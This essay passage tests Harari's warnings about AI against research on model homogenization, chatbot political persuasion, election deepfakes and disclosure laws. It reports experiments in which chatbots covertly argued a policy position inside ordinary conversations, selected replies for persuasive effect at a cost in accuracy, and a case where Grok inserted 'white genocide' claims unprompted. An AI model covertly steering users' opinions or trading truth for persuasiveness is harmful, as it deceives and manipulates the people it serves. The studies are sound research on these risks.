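The economist Pierre Lemieux accepted more of the 2023 essay than LeCun did. He wrote on Econlib in May 2023 that the future would be bleak if people built something like intelligence before they had educated themselves well enough to resist "snake-oil peddlers and tyrants". When a reader objected that the internet already had more political content than anybody could read, Lemieux defended Harari by saying that a hundred million bots repeating one claim would make that claim seem more believable.

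He rejected the remedy, writing that a state that controls AI would end up "unleashing the robots against disobedient individuals". He would rather leave AI free and spread it among individuals, companies and decentralised governments, and he compared a government monopoly on AI to one on guns.

Harari has not answered Lemieux directly, but he shares his fear of tyranny. He told Noema that AI might favour dictatorships, because large amounts of information overwhelm central planners but improve AI. He added that a dictatorship has no free press or independent courts to correct an AI's mistakes, and that an AI could easily manipulate a paranoid ruler. His 2023 proposal was also narrower than Lemieux suggests, because a regulator that tests products before their release does not own or operate them. Still, an agency that can ban chatbots could ban one that criticises the government, and Harari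 has not said how he would prevent that.

Lemieux's alternative works best if AI is a tool, because spreading tools among many owners limits what any tyrant can do with them. If AIs are agents that their owners cannot fully control, spreading them also creates more chances for control to fail.

### New moves and old metaphors

Whether AI makes new culture or averages the old is partly a question of evidence, and some of the earliest evidence comes from Go. AlphaGo started from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021 with the moves a Go program rated best. After programs overtook humans, the professionals chose better moves and more often played moves not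 found in any earlier recorded game. The improvement in quality is partly built into the measure, because copying a program raises a player's score. Novelty was judged against earlier games, so that problem doesn't affect the finding that new moves entered a human tradition thousands of years old.

Mathematics gives a stronger case. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The model used concepts that humans had developed, as any mathematician does, but "information retrieval" is an inadequate description of the result because nobody had written the answer down before.

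When given ordinary requests, however, language models often write similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and reported on 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

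*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) challenged how much these figures prove. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the earlier study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team collected answers from people, and fifty people might well choose the river too.

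Schaeffer and colleagues also asked each of 15 newer models for 50 metaphors about time. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers. Other metaphors included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Changing the prompt reliably made answers to such requests more varied. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this example favours the argument that models are all the same.

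Experiments with human writers avoid part of this difficulty, because they compare people who have AI help with people who don't. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes one by Padmakumar and He, in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with one that OpenAI had adjusted to suit human raters. Working with the adjusted model made different people's essays more alike. In another study, of 2,200 college admissions essays, each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model improved individual stories but made the stories more similar. It also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models kept the core content but made the writing simpler and more uniform.

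These results are compatible with the new moves and the new proof because they measure different things. A discovery needs only one successful attempt, while variety depends on the whole collection. In Go and mathematics, the system can also use the final score or a proof check to decide which of its strange attempts to keep. A request for a metaphor has no such test, so the model tends to give a likely answer, and much the same one to everybody who asks. A writer whose own story has improved has no reason to notice this similarity. Farrell and colleagues point out that models are most accurate where their training text is most plentiful. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) adds that homogenization grows as more people rely on the same few models.

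So far, a chatbot's everyday prose looks more like an average of human dreams than like an alien's. But the more alike chatbots are, the less a person learns by checking one against another. Harari worries most about songs, slogans and scriptures. No agreed test shows which of these are true or beautiful, but their success can be measured in clicks, donations, votes and converts. A system that tried thousands of versions of a slogan and kept whichever won the most support would be searching much as a Go program does, and selecting for support would not keep it close to what humans had written before, or to the truth.

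## What has happened since the warning

Researchers have since built a system that searches for persuasive words in roughly this way. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's political opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. With openly available models, this increased the effect of a conversation by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Across the study, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

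### Talking and tailoring

Harari predicted that a bot would "hone its messages" to each listener. Hackenburg and his co-authors tested this in three experiments. The experiments covered 19 language models and 707 political issues, and collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked for an average of nine minutes with an AI instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

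A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's views about 3 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, making the conversation 41% more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, a conversation was 52% more persuasive than a message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

Personal tailoring added very little. The researchers gave some models the participant's opinion and written reasons for it, and trained others on these together with details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points, and no method of tailoring added more than one. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a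 generic one. It found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which makes the persuasive advantage of conversation less certain than the British results alone suggest. A defender of Harari could say that a chatbot learns much more about someone in a year of daily use than a few personal details.

Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway voters before the 2024 American presidential election, the race Harari had named, and published the results in Nature in December 2025. About two months before the vote, 2,306 Americans each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and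 2020. The pro-Trump chatbot had a smaller effect on likely Harris voters. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles around their 2025 national elections, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. About a third of the effect lasted a month, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

Lin's chatbots relied mainly on politeness and evidence, and were far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false ones. People who changed their minds were therefore responding to what looked like good reasons, which differs from the exploitation of "weaknesses, biases and addictions" that Harari described. This is only partly reassuring, because few people can check two dozen claims during a short chat.

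The same technique can also remove false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in Science that a conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their choice by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Later trials support this, and nine of them found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect. In a follow-up that Waldron describes, the arguments worked even on people who thought they were talking to a human expert. Harari did not consider that an AI might dispel someone's illusions, although it would presumably do so only if its owners let it.

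After the Lemoine case, Harari had also asked what else AI could induce people to do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, offered 14,779 British adults the chance to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than one on a neutral topic. The chatbot versions that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI was mostly getting sympathisers to act. Signing a petition is also a much smaller sacrifice than losing a job, as Lemoine did.

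### A chatbot with a hidden purpose

The researchers in these studies paid participants who had agreed to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to Harari's all-purpose oracle. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. They asked voters who already used an AI to give the new chatbot that AI's summary of their preferences.

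After four weeks, the researchers divided people at random into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

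| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text about the policy | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |
| Increase in users' rating of the chatbot as "trying to persuade" | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

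The hidden effect is a one-point change in support, small enough that it could be chance. One reason it is so small is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest and were no more persuaded. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets may also be a weak argument.

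Users with the altered chatbot also rated it as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study. This fits poorly with Harari's idea of an illusion that nobody can detect. An owner who wants a larger effect has to make the chatbot argue more often or more forcefully, and then more people will notice. A crude example came in May 2025, when Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

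The experiment did not test all of Harari's worry. He feared an oracle that shapes opinion by emphasis, across every subject and over many years, whereas this chatbot dealt with one policy for eight weeks and was instructed to be restrained. Velez and colleagues respond that a general political slant would alter many replies, giving outside auditors more chances to detect it by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions. This safeguard depends on someone carrying out the audits. They also note that a small effect could matter in a close election.

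### Two American elections

AI-made advertising played little part in the 2024 presidential race. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found about $50,000 worth of AI-generated advertisements that cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). That figure doesn't cover fake news or anonymous posts. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, looked at 78 political uses of AI in elections around the world that year. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

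Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. Republicans then lost heavily in the November vote. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, named James Talarico, who won the Senate race in Texas, as one of the candidates deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) had targeted most. These results rule out a large advantage for whoever buys the most AI advertising, but not a small one, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without it. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, reported that researchers at a meeting in Washington just before the vote still had basic questions about how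 well AI works in elections.

Voters asked chatbots about the election, but this was a small part of chatbot use. In the last week of September 2026, Anthropic found that elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. Politics and social issues more broadly accounted for 5.75%. These are shares of conversations, not of voters, and someone who asks about a candidate only once may still act on the answer.

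The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Comparing different chatbots' answers about a faked photograph may therefore not expose the error.

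One objection to Harari, which a reader also put to Lemieux, fits most of this evidence. People have limited time to read, and AI makes a false story cheaper to write but doesn't make anyone read it. For example, campaigns spent the $187 million on promoting the advertisements, so they were still paying for attention after AI had made the content cheap. David Rand, a senior author of both December 2025 papers on persuasion, makes the similar point that chatbots can only persuade people who choose to engage with them.

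Propagandists can sometimes reach an existing audience, however. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Popular chatbots have a large audience too, and Harari's best reply to the objection is that people now bring their questions to AI without anyone having to attract them. So far most of those questions are about other things, which limits the opportunity, but that could change as people use chatbots for more of their lives.

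### Holy books

Harari's prediction about scripture soon led to a false news story. On 10 June 2023 a website called Slay News claimed that the World Economic Forum (WEF) wanted AI to rewrite the Bible and create "religions that are actually correct". A WEF spokesman told USA Today that the forum had never called for this. The story also called Harari a "top official" at the WEF, but he had only spoken at its events and held no post there.

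Fact-checkers agreed that the story was false but disagreed about whether Harari had said the quoted phrase. Snopes traced the story to the Frontiers Forum talk and concluded that he had never said the phrase, which was a bad paraphrase. The transcript of the talk contains only a milder remark, that the old claim of non-human authorship "could become true very, very quickly".

The words come from a different event, an interview with the journalist Pedro Pinto on 19 May 2023. The producer's page, FFMS's *Yuval Noah Harari live*, places it at the Estufa Fria in Lisbon. Lead Stories' *World Economic Forum Did NOT Call For 'Globalized New Bible'* transcribes the passage from a little over seven minutes into the video. Harari says that Gutenberg's press could not add a page to the Bible, while AI "can even write a new Bible". He then mimics a believer who insists that humans wrote every holy book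 except his own, and adds, "In a few years, there might be religions that are actually correct." PolitiFact quotes the same passage, and Summers's *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words* (2023) also places the remarks in the May interview.

In context, Harari's line is a joke about authorship. A religion that said a non-human intelligence had written its book would be right about that, even if its other claims were false. CNE.news, a Christian news site, noted that he said it "with a smirk", but The Christian Post's *Israeli futurist, author predicts AI will soon 'write a new Bible'* (2023) took it as a sincere claim that the new text might be true. Slay News reported the prediction as a proposal and attributed it to a more powerful speaker. Fact-checkers could refute the story with a public video, though one of them looked at the wrong speech.

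The prediction has come true only to a limited extent. In 2025 small online groups began to share mystical texts about spirals and recursion that their members had written with chatbots. In January 2026 AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for bots, posted verses for a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Its members were bots, and the people running them could tell them what to write. There is no reliable count of human believers for either. According to Harari, QAnon had millions of followers, and its messages mattered politically because people acted on them.

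### Attachment and disclosure

Harari's prediction about fake intimacy has more evidence to support it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, or roughly 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI based the estimate on its own analysis of users' messages. The estimate doesn't cover apps that offer an AI friend or partner, where attachment is the purpose of the product.

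It is less clear that attachment gives a chatbot power over opinions. In the experiment on basic income, hidden persuasion shifted the opinions of people who trusted the chatbot by 0.060 standard deviations and those of the rest by 0.021. The difference could easily be due to chance, and trust is a much weaker attachment than love.

Legislators have acted on Harari's disclosure rule. California had a narrow version before he wrote. Since July 2019, it has been illegal there to use a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. A second California law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Operators must repeat this reminder at least every three hours to users they know to be minors.

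The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further. Article 50 requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also requires anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. Much of the machine-written culture that Harari had in mind could go unlabelled under the exception for reviewed text.

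The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted a stricter rule. In an essay for The Atlantic in May 2023, a few weeks after Harari's, he argued that governments should outlaw "counterfeit people", meaning AIs that pass as human. He compared them to counterfeit money and wanted to punish both those who make them and those who pass them on. Like Harari, he thought such AIs threatened democracy.

Neither rule would have prevented the persuasion in the experiments with voters. Lin and colleagues told participants that they were talking to an AI, and Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) adds that participants knew it would try to persuade them. Many changed their minds anyway. A label does stop large numbers of bots from passing as citizens, but people who know they are talking to a machine still have to judge whether what it tells them is true.
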